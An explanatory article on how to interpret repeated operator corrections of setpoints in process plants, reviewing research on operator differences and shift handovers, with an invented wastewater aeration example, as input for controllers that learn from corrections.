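# Telling operator preference from noise, habit and shift-to-shift variation in plant corrections

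## What does a log of operator corrections contain, and what can a repeated correction mean?

A process plant turns a steady flow of material into something else, such as crude oil into petrol, or sewage into water clean enough for a river. Automatic controllers do most of the minute-by-minute work, while an operator in the control room supervises the process and may change its settings. The most basic setting is the setpoint, the target value for a controller, such as a temperature or an oxygen level. For example, a controller speeds up a blower when the oxygen in a tank falls below its setpoint and slows the blower down when the oxygen rises above it.

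Many plants add a second layer of control that calculates targets for dozens of variables at once and pushes the process towards the cheapest or most profitable point within the limits. An operator who does not want the process to go that far can set a limit clamp, which is an upper or lower bound on what the controller may do. *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) describes a refinery unit with 47 variables where a limit can have both a value in the technical documentation and a temporary value that an operator sets, usually to steady part of the plant during a disturbance. A correction is any change that an operator makes to a setpoint or limit that the controller proposed.

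Plants run day and night, so operators work in shifts set by a rota. At the Buncefield fuel depot in southern England, which exploded in December 2005, eight supervisors worked 12-hour shifts in blocks of five, according to *Buncefield*, the investigation report by the regulator, the COMAH Competent Authority. With 12-hour shifts, one person hands a running process to another twice a day.

Corrections matter more once the controller learns. Experiments on a live plant are expensive and sometimes dangerous, so engineers often train a learning controller offline, on stored data, and let it continue learning in service. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes an acidity controller for a real open photobioreactor, a vessel for growing organisms in light. Engineers trained it on the trajectories of a conventional controller, then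 fine-tuned it daily on the live system. Controllers need to keep learning because plants change over time. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with a water treatment plant in Alberta whose behaviour shifts with rainfall, temperature, filter condition and sensor drift. Their system predicts the plant's sensor readings but does not control it. In June 2026 the company RLCore announced a continually learning layer that runs alongside existing controls in water and wastewater plants.

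Operators do not accept every machine learning recommendation. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* reports acceptance rates from about 40% at one site to 90% for blower setpoints at a plant in Pima County. A controller that learns from corrections treats each refusal as evidence of how the plant should run, but whether that evidence is good depends on why the operator refused.

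### What the log records

A correction log is a time-stamped record of corrections, with the plant's state and, where known, who was on duty. Somebody usually has to assemble it from the historian, the database in which a plant stores its sensor readings and events. The most important part is the audit trail, which records every interaction with the control system, including setpoint changes, valve movements and start-ups. Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues, researchers at the automation company ABB, describe such a trail in *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, using data from a medium-sized power plant that stores 8,000 signals and generates about 80 million events a year. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Managing the unexpected* that plants rarely analyse these records, and that one gas company's recording methods made it hard to extract any meaningful measure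 of behaviour.

Individual log entries contain little information. GE's change-approval log covers only the points that need approval. It records the time, the user who entered the setpoint, the user who verified it, the computer, the old value and the new value, and each user can add a comment of up to 80 characters. In VTScada, another control-room package, the default log of operator actions includes the username, the name of the point, the new value and the workstation, but a plant can switch the logging off.

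Neither list includes the value that the controller had proposed. GE's old value can substitute for it only if the controller had written that value and nobody had changed it since. The log in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) has separate fields for the setting the AI suggested, the setting the human chose and the difference between them, but it comes from a simulator.

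Even the operator's name can be missing or wrong. Lemay, Sadighian and Fernandez (2016), in *Lightweight Journaling for SCADA Systems via Event Correlation*, noted that control software typically kept no record of who did what. With five operators in the room, the workstation logs could not show which of them had acted. Their method matches each command on the network to whoever had logged in at the workstation that sent it. This identifies the login rather than the person, so if the day operator leaves a session open, the night operator's corrections are recorded under the day operator's name.

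A log of changes also omits the proposals that an operator looked at and left alone. The absence of a correction doesn't always mean that the operator agreed. In *Switching off*, an article on why operators turn advanced controllers off, the control consultant Boder mentions that a few sites lock most limits so that operators can change only the essential ones. An operator at such a site may object to a locked limit every day without ever producing a correction.

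### What the log leaves out

The log's biggest omission is the operator's reason for the correction. An optional eighty-character comment can't hold much explanation, so analysts try to infer the reason. Schmidt and colleagues assume that some state of the plant triggered each intervention. They compare the sensor values just before it with long-run averages and treat the signals that stand out as candidate causes. This is sensible, but it can find only causes that affected the recorded sensor values, and sensor records have gaps. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) uses two years of data from the full-scale Avedøre wastewater plant, with 43% of the values missing.

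A reading the operator distrusts is worse than a missing one, because the log then holds a wrong number next to a correction that makes sense only if you know the number is wrong. At Buncefield, the level gauge on one tank stuck 14 times in a little over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. They didn't always log the fault, and none of the 14 occasions reached the electronic defect log. *The Buncefield Incident* (2013) recounts that the gauge's history had to come from shift logs, service reports and an analysis of the gauge's own data. To a controller with only the level signal, the tank would have appeared to stop filling.

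An operator may also make a correction because of a phone call from the field. *Communication and Control Rooms* (Terranova and Wagner, 2018) draws on workload assessments with more than 900 controllers (the pipeline industry's word for operators) in 69 control rooms. The controllers spent about 7% of their time on the phone or radio and almost 9% talking face to face, roughly a sixth of their time in total. If a technician calls to warn that a pump is vibrating and the operator lowers a setpoint in response, the log may record only the lower setpoint.

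### Six explanations of a repeated change

When operators make the same correction shift after shift, such as raising a setpoint, they may be acting on a shared objective, a goal or constraint that holds for the plant whoever is on duty. According to Boder, this commonly happens when the engineers left out a constraint that matters to operations, or when a new one appeared after they built the controller. If the operators do share an objective, the controller should learn the correction and apply it on every shift.

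The change may instead express one person's preference. Each of the eight Buncefield supervisors used the tank alarm levels "in their own way", and the written procedures gave no guidance on when, if ever, to fill a tank past them. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) reports from interviews with particle accelerator operators that each operator decides how finely to tune the machine when no experimenter has asked for a change and no alarm has gone off. Such a preference appears in the data as an operator offset, the consistent difference between one operator's settings and those of colleagues under the same conditions.

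Habit produces similar entries without a current goal. A cue such as the start of a shift triggers the action, even when its outcome no longer matters. An operator who raised a setpoint every evening to make up for a weak blower might keep doing so after the plant replaces the blower.

Noise is the variation in corrections that no recorded condition, person or time explains, so what counts as noise depends on what the log records. One of the accelerator operators said that operators are pickier about tuning when a shift is slow. The variation this causes is noise in a log that has no measure of workload, but a count of alarms per hour may explain some of it.

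An unrecorded plant condition, such as a stuck gauge or a sticking valve, can produce consistent corrections. *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems* (2020), a guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists frequent setpoint changes as one sign of a control loop that works badly. Operators sometimes change the setpoint to speed up a slow controller. This is a problem for a system that learns from the log, because the logged value is then not the one the operator wants. For example, an operator who wants 1.8 may enter 2.2 to get there sooner.

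A clamp that an operator forgot to remove looks the same in the log as one the operator still wants. Vargan and colleagues explain that an operator should remove a clamp when the disturbance that prompted it ends, and that a clamp left in place can "throttle" the plant. In 48 hours of refinery data, they found one clamp that an operator had held for 12 hours and then removed, and two others that they thought needed a closer look.

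Finally, the handover between shifts can generate corrections. The Buncefield supervisors tried to allow 15 minutes for it, without pay, and their paperwork recorded the situation at the end of the shift but not the incidents during it. Terranova and Wagner heard of handovers that took place without a complete written log. An incoming operator who cannot tell why a setpoint has its current value may put it back to a familiar one. Operators on different shifts can also approach the same problem differently, so AIChE advises engineers to talk to operators from several shifts. Boder warns that a shift may have missed the training.

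Several of these explanations can apply in one plant. Boder once examined a refinery optimiser that had been switched off for quite a while. The operators had gradually clamped most of the limits until it had no room to optimise. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. He says operators reject a controller because, among other reasons, it lacks a constraint, its model is wrong, they were poorly trained, or they simply like running the unit by hand. Nobody could tell from the clamps alone which of these applied.

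### An invented example: the aeration tank

The plant, operators and corrections in this example are invented, but the setting is real and common. In a wastewater plant's aeration tank, blowers push air into the water to supply oxygen to the microorganisms that digest the waste. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Optimize Dissolved Oxygen-Based Control Strategy for Aeration Process* (2021) gives a typical recommended dissolved oxygen level of 1.0 to 2.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L) and reports that aeration often uses more than half of a plant's energy. Too little air deprives the microorganisms of oxygen, while too much wastes power and makes the sludge settle poorly.

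In the invented tank, the controller proposes an oxygen setpoint of 1.5 mg/L. Supplying more oxygen uses more energy but lowers the risk of an ammonia breach, meaning a discharge with more ammonia than the permit allows. Four operators each correct the proposal four times per shift.

| Operator | Average correction (mg/L) | Average setpoint after correction (mg/L) | Corrections | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
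| A | +0.50 | 2.00 | 20 | 5 |
| B | +0.10 | 1.60 | 20 | 5 |
| C | +0.15 | 1.65 | 20 | 5 |
| D | +0.45 | 1.95 | 4 | 1 |

Each operator's own corrections vary around these averages with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.20 mg/L.

All four operators raise the setpoint on average. The plant may need more oxygen, or the operators may all be responding to the same difficulty by adding air that does no good. *Aeration Control Using Continuous Dissolved Oxygen Monitoring* describes a real plant, at the University of California, Davis, where operators controlled the air by hand, struggled to keep oxygen stable as the flow varied, and typically supplied too much air.

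The crudest learning rule would average all 64 corrections, giving +0.26 mg/L and a setpoint of 1.76 mg/L, which matches no operator's average. If A and D add oxygen because they have seen ammonia climb under certain loads, averaging removes about half of a real safety margin only because B and C supplied 40 of the 64 entries.

Now suppose that A just likes a comfortable reserve. A controller that copies A turns one person's routine into plant policy, and the plant pays for aeration at 2.00 mg/L on every shift. B and C would have to correct downwards by about 0.40 and 0.35 mg/L to return to their usual levels, so the controller's mistake would create a new set of consistent corrections in the log. The opposite mistake is to treat a shared objective as a personal preference. The controller would then offer 2.00 mg/L to A and 1.60 mg/L to B, and the tank's protection against a breach would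 depend on who was on shift.

Mistaking noise for a goal does less harm each time but happens more often. A correction of +0.30 from B is only one standard deviation above B's average, so a controller that responded to every such entry would move the setpoint unnecessarily.

A repeated correction can also compensate for a faulty probe. If the oxygen sensor reads 0.4 mg/L too high and only A knows, A's setpoint of 2.00 holds the true level at 1.60, while B's setpoint of 1.60 holds it at 1.20. A's correction is right only while the fault lasts. After a technician recalibrates the probe, a controller that has learned 2.00 as a goal will over-aerate the tank until somebody notices.

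D is the hardest case because its average looks much like A's, but all four corrections come from a single shift. Perhaps the previous operator left the tank short of air, or a strong load arrived that day. Simethy and colleagues built their simulator to compare aeration plans over the next 12 to 36 hours, so one operator's settings may well still be affecting the ammonia when the next operator takes over. Forty more corrections from the same shift would not show whether the +0.45 comes from D or from that day's conditions, so a few from a different shift would be more useful.

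## How much do operators of the same plant differ?

Suppose operator A always runs the aeration tank with more oxygen than operator B. This may be a difference in style, because A chooses a higher setpoint than B would under the same conditions. It may be a difference in skill, for example because A needs more air to hold the same ammonia level. Or it may be a difference in assignment, because the roster gives A the shifts when the heavy loads arrive. A difference in assignment would disappear if the two swapped shifts. An operator offset is a difference in style, but a raw average from a log mixes all three, as do many studies of operators.

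### Fuel use at five power plants

The most careful measurements come from power stations. Bushnell and Wolfram (2009), in *The Guy at the Controls*, tested whether the operator affects how much fuel a plant burns. At a coal plant, the operator can change the feed rate of powdered coal, the number of burners running, their air supply and, on some boilers, their angle. Automatic controllers handle all of this to some degree, and the operator adjusts or overrides them. The operator also decides when to blast steam at the boiler tubes to remove soot, which insulates the tubes and wastes heat. Managers remembered one unmotivated operator who would trigger all the soot blowers at once and "go have a sandwich", and described another as a virtuoso at balancing the settings.

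The US Environmental Protection Agency collects hourly fuel and output data from almost every fossil-fuelled power plant, originally to police pollution. Bushnell and Wolfram matched these data to shift records from three companies, covering five plants that they call A to E. Their measure was the heat rate, which is the heat content of the fuel divided by the electricity produced, so a lower heat rate is better. They then estimated this equation separately for each plant:

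ln(heat rate) = aᵢ + b₁ ln(output) + b₂ (change in ln(output) since the previous hour) + b₃X + uⱼ + error

The quantity of interest is aᵢ, the average effect of operator i after adjusting for the other terms in the equation. The term uⱼ captures fixed differences between generating units, and X stands for outdoor temperature, shift type and the first four hours after a start-up.

These adjustments matter because conditions can easily produce differences as large as those between operators. At plant A, each extra degree Fahrenheit raised the heat rate by about 0.05%, so an operator whose shifts were 30 degrees warmer would look 1.5% worse from temperature alone. Two hours after a start, the heat rate at plant B was nearly 40% higher than normal.

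Output is harder to adjust for. The equation has to include it because most plants burn fuel more efficiently at high output. But an operator may cut output because a broken coal mill has already hurt efficiency, in which case the low output is a result of the problem and the adjustment goes wrong. Bushnell and Wolfram therefore used electricity demand in the plant's state as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects output but is unrelated to faults at the plant, since one broken mill doesn't change how much electricity a whole state uses. In effect, they predicted output from state demand and used the prediction in place of the real output.

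At plant B this changed the coefficient on output only from −0.121 to −0.119. It also doesn't correct for which operators work which shifts. If the mill is out of action for two weeks, whoever works most of that time gets a worse heat rate.

| Plant | Fuel | What the shift records identify | Hourly observations | Gap between best and worst | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coal | Individuals | 7,578 | Over 3% | 2.23 | .01 |
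| B | Gas | Individuals and pairs | 33,490 | 1.9% | 3.90 | Below .0001 |
| C | Gas | Four crews | 18,003 | 0.2% | 0.39 | .76 |
| D | Gas and oil | Four crews | 28,790 | At most 0.2% | 0.11 | .95 |
| E | Gas | Four crews | 15,339 | At most 0.2% | 0.42 | .74 |

The F-statistic tests whether all the operators at a plant could have the same effect. If they do, F should be around 1, and p is the probability of getting an F at least as large as the one observed.

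Even a 3% gap is costly because fuel is by far the largest cost of running such a plant. Bushnell and Wolfram estimated that plant A would save about $3.5 million a year if every operator matched the best one. They assumed that the unit ran at 90% of capacity on fuel costing $25 per megawatt-hour, which works out to a yearly fuel bill of roughly $187 million. The estimated saving is about 2% of that bill, so the average operator was about 2% behind the best.

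Plants C, D and E may have shown no differences between operators because each crew label probably covered several people, and averaging over people shrinks the differences between labels. All three plants belonged to one company, whose shift records were two single-page printouts showing when its four crews worked. Each crew was on duty for almost 2,200 hours a year, more than one senior employee would normally work.

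A rough calculation suggests that it would take a lot of averaging within crews to produce a gap as small as plant C's. If the operator effects at plant B follow a bell curve, a gap of 1.9% between the extremes of sixteen operators implies a standard deviation of about 0.5%. Four individuals drawn from that curve would typically show a gap of 1.1%, and four crews of two people each would still show about 0.8%. The gap at plant C was 0.2%, with a standard error of 0.19%. The calculation somewhat understates the case for the crew explanation, because estimation error inflates the spread at plant B and crews that exchanged members would look more alike.

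Engineers also told Bushnell and Wolfram that operators have less influence at gas plants than at coal plants. This can't be the whole answer either, since plant B burns gas and its operators clearly differed.

The remaining explanation is that the operators at the three plants had less to decide. Staff at plant C described an in-house program that told operators the best settings, and the company's managers were convinced that such systems would greatly reduce or remove operator effects. Plant B is a partial counterexample, because it installed optimisation software midway through the study and its operator effects did not detectably change. But it had bought the software to cut nitrogen oxide emissions, and only nine operators worked both before and after the installation. Recommended settings seem the most plausible explanation for the null results, but the three plants also shared an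 owner, a crude roster and a fuel, so the data can't settle the question. If this explanation is right, the size of operator differences depends partly on how much advice the control system gives.

The positive results at plants A and B have weaknesses too. The equation has no measure of fuel quality, which matters for coal. Some operators at plant A logged only 120 hours in the year, or fifteen shifts, and a bad batch of coal could affect much of that time. The standard errors allow for correlated errors within a day, but a worn part can affect efficiency for weeks, so the p-value of .01 may be too small. However, nobody signed the operator log for 24% of plant A's producing hours, and Bushnell and Wolfram argue that errors in the shift records, together with the missing information on supporting staff, would make their estimates too small. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller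 than 3%.

Operators can also affect each other's results. In 1995 a coal plant in England started paying bonuses, worth about 1% of annual pay, to shifts that ran more efficiently than the others. Managers found that some operators avoided blowing soot for their entire shift, leaving the job to the next one, or fired all the blowers in the last few minutes so that the next shift had to deal with the residue. The plant scrapped the scheme and rewarded the pooled performance of all shifts instead, after which managers claimed an improvement of about half a percent. Few plants will have sabotage on this scale, but any measure of a shift's results includes the effects of what the previous shift left behind, so an operator who always takes over from a careless colleague will look less skilled than they are.

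Even if the gap were exactly 3% after perfect adjustment for conditions, it might not reflect a difference in skill. Bushnell and Wolfram note that saving fuel often conflicts with reducing emissions. An operator who burns a bit more fuel to keep emissions down has a different priority from colleagues, but would rank as worse on fuel data alone.

### Mineral processing plants

Two studies from 2010 used process data from mineral processing, the industry that separates valuable minerals from ore. In *Comparison of operator performance in a mineral processing plant*, Pietilä and Haavisto (2010) grouped measurements of the key process variables according to which operator was on duty. They found statistically significant differences between operators in most of the variables. They mainly used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the measurements from lowest to highest and checks whether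 the average rank differs between groups. Using ranks stops a few extreme readings during an upset from dominating the result. They then compared pairs of operators.

Significance is easy to obtain with this kind of data, though. The test assumes independent measurements, but most process variables drift slowly, so the reading at 10:01 is nearly the same as the one at 10:00. The 480 one-minute readings in an eight-hour shift may carry only as much information as a handful of independent ones. If the ore changes from day to day, almost any two groups of shifts will differ "significantly", even if the operators' names were assigned at random. A good check would be to shuffle the names between whole shifts a thousand times, rerun the test each time, and count how often the shuffled data give a result as strong as the real one.

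Pietilä and Haavisto interpreted the differences as signs of different control strategies and skills. This is a reasonable guess, but sorting data by who was on duty can't rule out that some operators had harder ore to process.

Haavisto and Remes (2010), in *Data-based skill evaluation of human operators in process industry*, compared five groups of operators who ran the same process. Performance varied "notably", even though all the operators had at least some experience of the process. Haavisto and Remes clustered the data and drew a self-organising map, a grid on which an algorithm places similar plant states close together, so that an analyst can see which regions each group tends to occupy.

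A map like this helps with assignment, because an analyst can compare two groups within one region, where the recorded conditions are similar. But the state of the plant depends partly on what the operators do. A good crew may act early enough that the process rarely enters an unstable region. Comparing crews only within unstable regions would then ignore the main thing the good crew does well. It is safer to match on conditions that operators can't influence, such as the composition of the incoming ore, and not on anything their decisions affect.

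Such differences might come from operators' training and working conditions. For *The control room operator*, Li, McKee and colleagues (2011) studied two types of Australian mineral processing plants through observation, interviews, surveys and documents. Operators typically controlled the process passively. They mistrusted or ignored alarms, and distrusted, rejected or didn't fully understand much of the technology. The researchers blame poor displays, too little training, badly divided tasks and poor shift handovers. An operator who never learned what a control function does may avoid it as consistently as one who objects to it. Passive control also means fewer corrections, so a log from such a plant would contain little information about many operators.

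### Differences in the settings themselves

A controller that learns from corrections needs data on how settings differ between people, but the direct evidence is old and fairly thin. Attwood (1970), in *The interaction between human and automatic control*, observed and interviewed machine operators at three paper mills, who controlled basis weight (the weight of a given area of paper) with a valve called the stuff gate. Umbers (1976) reviews this and other early work in *A Study of Cognitive Skills in Complex Systems*. The operators knew which valve changes they needed for various paper weights, but their figures and allowances "differed materially" from person to person. Umbers notes that Attwood did not indicate whether the differences affected performance.

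In another paper-machine study that Umbers reviews, by Beishon in 1966, two operators thought that one division on a gauge meant one unit, and a third thought it meant half a unit. This disagreement could produce a stable difference between their settings even if all three wanted the same paper.

A more recent example, Cox (2023), *Data-Driven Control Insights*, comes from the software company Seeq, so it's partly an advertisement. It compares the share of time that three crews kept each of 21 controllers in manual mode. All three crews left two of the controllers in manual, and the valves turned out to be the wrong size. Crew 3 differed from the others on two more controllers. It ran a new temperature controller in automatic less than half the time, and the plant responded with more training. It also ran a pressure controller in manual 15% to 50% of the time. When engineers asked why, the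 crew explained that the controller always started to oscillate after a procedure that the plant scheduled only on their shift.

The data show much the same pattern for the temperature and pressure controllers, with Crew 3 avoiding automatic mode and the other two crews not. For the pressure controller, the cause was purely assignment, and any crew on that shift might have done the same. No one could have learned this from the percentages. Cox mentions no conversation that explained the pattern for the temperature controller, so it's hard to know whether Crew 3 really needed the training.

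Cox also counts setpoint changes on a reactor feed, where the rules allowed one change an hour of at most 0.5 units. Crew 2 made the fewest oversized changes but often made several changes within an hour. An operator's style therefore includes the size and timing of changes as well as the average setpoint.

*An Operator Behavior Model for Thermal Control of Blast Furnace* (Hashimoto, Masuda and Yasuhara, 2022) describes a neural network trained to imitate blast furnace operators, who adjust the rate of coal injection to keep the molten iron at its target temperature. Operators generally change the rate by 5 kilograms of coal per tonne of iron at a time, so on this furnace they could differ mainly in when they act and in which direction. The network used the trends of five process variables to predict whether the operators would raise, lower or hold the coal rate in the next hour.

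Its accuracy was 71%, lower than the roughly 77% that a model would have scored on the test data by always predicting "hold". The network did learn something, since it matched about 37% of the actual changes, roughly three times what random guesses at the same frequency would achieve, and almost never predicted a change in the wrong direction.

The unmatched changes could partly reflect personal style, but the network couldn't detect it because its inputs don't include who was on duty. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute some of the misses to operators using information missing from the data, such as the colour and particle size of the raw material.

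Another problem is that Hashimoto and colleagues relabelled some of the operators' actions in the training data as "hold" because they considered those actions wrong. If an operator raised the coal rate and the iron was more than 10°C above target ten hours later, the increase counted as a mistake. This makes sense for building a better controller, provided that everyone is aiming at the target. But if an operator deliberately runs the furnace hot to keep it from getting too cold, the relabelling would delete much of the evidence of that preference before training began.

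Operator differences also seem to depend on what the plant is doing. Umbers describes Spencer's 1962 study of a washing plant, which found that operators differed only under abnormal conditions. In a simulated air traffic control task from 1971, Sperandio found that controllers agreed on the landing order when traffic was light, because direct routes were available, and when it was heavy, because they fell back on standard procedures. They disagreed most in moderate traffic, when they had the most freedom to choose.

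These findings are compatible if freedom of choice matters most, since the abnormal conditions in a washing plant may be the ones that no procedure covers. Li, Powell and McKeague (2012), in *Unlocking Processing Potential by Empowering Our Operators*, add that expert systems in mineral processing cope with small changes but usually fail when the feed changes a lot, and that a skilled operator is then crucial. Two operators could therefore look identical over a month of quiet operation, yet handle a storm or a new ore completely differently.

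### Designs that separate style, skill and assignment

The cleanest way to remove the effect of assignment is to give everyone the same conditions in a simulator. Amazu and colleagues tested 92 participants on three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, with each fault starting at the same moment for everyone. They split the participants into four groups of 23 with different alarm systems and support tools, so people can only be compared fairly within a group. Most participants were master's students, and the average age was 25. Experienced operators may well differ from each other in ways that students don't.

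A difference in style can also look like a difference in skill in their accuracy score, which measured how far a participant's setting was from the middle of the range in the written procedure. Someone who deliberately stayed near the top of the permitted range for extra safety would score poorly without breaking any rule.

Umbers gave engineers who balance supply and demand on a gas network a harder, simulated version of their own job. They behaved much as they did at work, and their performance differed little. But when they talked through their thinking as they worked, Umbers found that they made predictions in different ways. A study like Bushnell and Wolfram's would have missed this difference in style because the engineers' results were so similar.

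Real equipment can offer similar control if the settings are fixed in advance. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) describes an experimental distillation plant where a stored recipe sets the pressure, the heat supply and the reflux ratio, which governs how much condensed liquid flows back into the column. An electronic journal links every run to an anonymised operator, the feed mixture, the ambient conditions and the installed version of the plant. The researchers built the dataset to detect faults, but records like these would let an analyst compare different people running the same recipe on the same mixture. Any differences would come from how they carried out the recipe or from conditions that the journal did not record. Because the recipe fixes the settings, the comparison would not show which ones the operators would have chosen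 themselves.

Most plants can't randomise their rosters or run recipes for research, but holidays, sick leave and crew changes still move operators between shifts. If A keeps adding extra oxygen after moving to a new crew, the difference comes from A. If A stops and A's replacement starts adding it, the cause is the shift. A single swap could coincide with a change in the weather, so the comparison needs several swaps involving different people. It also needs a record of who actually worked, because the planned roster assigns covered shifts to the wrong person, and those are the most informative shifts in the log.

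Swaps can't separate style from skill, since an operator brings both to any shift. To separate them, the analyst needs both the settings and the results, plus an agreed aim. Suppose A and B face the same load in a simulator of the aeration tank and are told to keep ammonia below the permit limit using as little power as possible. If A uses more power than B to get the same ammonia level, A is less skilled at this task. If they perform equally well in the simulator, but A goes back to a setting of 2.00 mg/L in the real tank under the same conditions, then A can run the tank on less air and is choosing not to.

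## What does a shift handover do to corrections?

When operator B relieves operator A, the person at the controls, the time of day and the operator's knowledge of the plant all change. Any of these changes can alter the settings, so a controller that compares A's last hour with B's first hour may find a difference even if A and B want the same thing.

### Corrections without a disagreement

The US Department of Energy (DOE, 1993) advises incoming operators to review the logs, the status boards and the round sheets, where staff record readings from their inspection rounds. An operator who has just done this is likely to find something to adjust, such as an oxygen level that drifted while A was busy. A would have made the same change after noticing the drift.

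The newcomer also knows less than the person leaving. Operators at the US accelerator laboratory Fermilab typically return after about 16 hours away, according to *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System*. The crew chief briefs them, and then the previous shift tells them in detail what happened and what needs attention. Without these briefings, they might try to fix a machine that colleagues had taken offline on purpose. They also need to be told which alarms their colleagues have bypassed, because they have no proper reference for checking this. One operator bypassed an alarm, forgot about it, and remembered only after noticing something irregular, which a newcomer who hadn't been told about the bypass could not have done.

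Suppose A raises the oxygen setpoint in the aeration tank at 18:40 because a tanker of strong industrial waste is due. B arrives at 19:00, sees normal ammonia and an unusually high setpoint, and lowers it. The log now contains one correction up and one down, twenty minutes apart, which looks like a disagreement. But B might have left the setpoint alone if A had mentioned the tanker.

Missing information can also make B repeat A's correction. If A raises the setpoint because ammonia is climbing, and the tank takes an hour to respond, B may see ammonia still climbing and raise the setpoint again. From the log, the operators would then appear to want twice as much extra oxygen as either of them does. In *A Critical Shift*, Plocher, Laberge and Thompson (2012) describe a far more serious case. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, operators resumed a start-up without considering how far the previous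 shift had got. This contributed to an overflow, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people.

An operator who is unsure may also go back to a familiar value, and sometimes the control system makes this easy. Fermilab's system can restore saved settings after a failure, but it saves them only when an operator asks. If nobody saved the settings after the last change, restoring them would undo that change even if nobody objected to it.

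### Activity over the shift and the day

*Three-process model of supervisory activity over 24 hours* (1998) has the most direct evidence on what happens after a handover. It covers an automated workshop in a chemical plant, where shifts changed at 04:00, 12:00 and 20:00. Researchers stayed with the crews for full shifts and recorded every screen page that eight control-room operators from four teams opened over 18 shifts.

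The operators opened many more pages at the start of a shift, and the number then fell rapidly. Their activity also followed a daily rhythm, lowest at night and highest in the afternoon. The peak at the 04:00 shift start is the most informative result, because a daily rhythm alone would predict little activity at that hour.

The shifts always changed at the same times, though, so 05:30 always fell in the second hour of a shift. To separate the effect of the body's rhythm from that of the handover, an analyst has to assume something about the shape of each, for example that the first rises and falls once in 24 hours while the second repeats every eight. The researchers describe the decline over the shift as a "fatigue" factor, but it could also happen because operators have caught up and need to look at fewer pages.

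The bigger limitation is that the researchers counted screen pages, not setpoint changes. If an operator made one correction for every 20 pages, an hour with 60 pages would produce three corrections and an hour with 20 pages only one, even if the operator's preference stayed the same. But the ratio probably isn't constant, since an operator may open the first pages of a shift just to get oriented. In an earlier French study of process operators, *Horaires de travail et organisation de l'activité de surveillance*, De Terssac, Queinnec and Thon (1983) found that working procedures also varied between shifts. In the middle of the night and in the afternoon, operators reorganised how they monitored the process, including which information they put first.

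The closest evidence on actual changes to settings comes from a hospital. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units through an analytical approach* (Fidler, Pelter and colleagues, 2017) covers a month of data from five intensive care units. Nurses made 811 changes to the heart rates that would trigger an alarm. They made the most changes in the periods starting at 07:00 and 19:00, when they changed shift. Hospital policy required them to review the settings at handover, so the peaks do not necessarily mean that the day and night nurses wanted different limits.

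The median change was only 5 beats per minute for the upper limit and 1 for the lower, and alarms were no less frequent after a patient's first adjustment. A system that treated each change as a considered preference would be learning partly from a review that had little effect.

However, the timing only suggests a handover effect. Judging by their statistical test, Fidler and colleagues appear to have divided the day into six periods, presumably of four hours each, so some of the "handover" changes could have come hours after the handover. The alarms also varied over the day, and nurses adjusted limits sooner when alarms were more frequent.

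Manual changes can cluster at certain times of day even without a handover. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) includes a plot of manual thermostat changes in homes with only one occupant. The changes peaked in the middle of weekday mornings and again in the evening, probably because people were leaving for work, staying at home or going to bed at times that didn't match the programmed schedule. A cluster of corrections at 07:00 in a plant could likewise come from a load that rises every morning.

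### How much the incoming operator learns

If missing information causes some of the corrections, a better handover should prevent them. In *Effective Shift Handover*, Plocher, Yin and colleagues tested with ten pairs of operators at the Engen refinery in Durban, South Africa, whether a more structured logbook helps. On a simulated distillation unit, one operator dealt with a power interruption or a burst steam line, shut the unit down, wrote the log and briefed a partner, who had to restart the unit. The two then swapped roles and worked through the other emergency.

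In the first trial, every pair used the refinery's existing logbook, which had general headings such as "Safety" and "Equipment". In the second, they used a logbook with detailed headings from a checklist, and the outgoing operator had to say if there was nothing to report under a heading.

| Measure | Existing logbook | Checklist logbook | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected items that the outgoing operator logged | 57% | 76% | Below .02 |
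| Items that the incoming operator recalled | 42% | 51% | .12 |
| Questions answered correctly during the restart | 49% | 56% | .11 |
| Length of the handover | 280 seconds | 324 seconds | .13 |

The logs clearly improved, but the improvement in recall was not significant. Plocher and colleagues label the p-value of .12 as one-tailed, meaning that they tested only for an improvement. However, their test statistic gives .12 for a two-tailed test and about .06 for a one-tailed test. Both values miss the usual threshold of .05, although .06 would pass the looser threshold of .10 that they had chosen for this exploratory study.

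The fixed order of the trials is a more serious problem. Plocher and colleagues put the ordinary logbook first so that operators couldn't learn the checklist and then apply it to the logbook. But this gave the checklist all the benefit of practice. The person who wrote the second log had just been the incoming operator in the first trial and had answered questions about what the partner passed on, so they would have had a good idea of what to write down even without a checklist. The researchers had also designed the emergencies to include at least one event for each checklist category. A fairer design would have given half the pairs the checklist first.

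The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a research group led by Honeywell, funded the experiment, which ran on Honeywell's simulator and logbook software. In *A Critical Shift*, written for trade readers, Plocher and colleagues call the results "conclusive". That is too strong for the logs, given the fixed order, and wrong for recall.

The low recall with both logbooks matters more for a learning controller. The incoming operators had a median of about 20 years in operations and had just had a briefing of around five minutes, but they recalled only about half of the items. If the reason for a setpoint change is no more memorable than the average item, the next operator will often not know it. An ordinary shift has less to report than an emergency shutdown, so recall is probably better on most days, and operators can look things up in the log. The experiment supports only the first step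 of the explanation, that a lot of information gets lost, because it didn't measure whether the incoming operators reversed their partners' settings.

### Comparing corrections before and after a handover

No published plant study appears to break down setpoint changes by time since handover. Cox comes closest, but counts changes by crew over whole eight-hour shifts, which mixes the first hour with the other seven. Miller, Apple and colleagues (2022), in a patent application from Schneider Electric, write that companies typically don't measure variation between operators and shifts. They list "shift transition variation" among the quantities a system could calculate.

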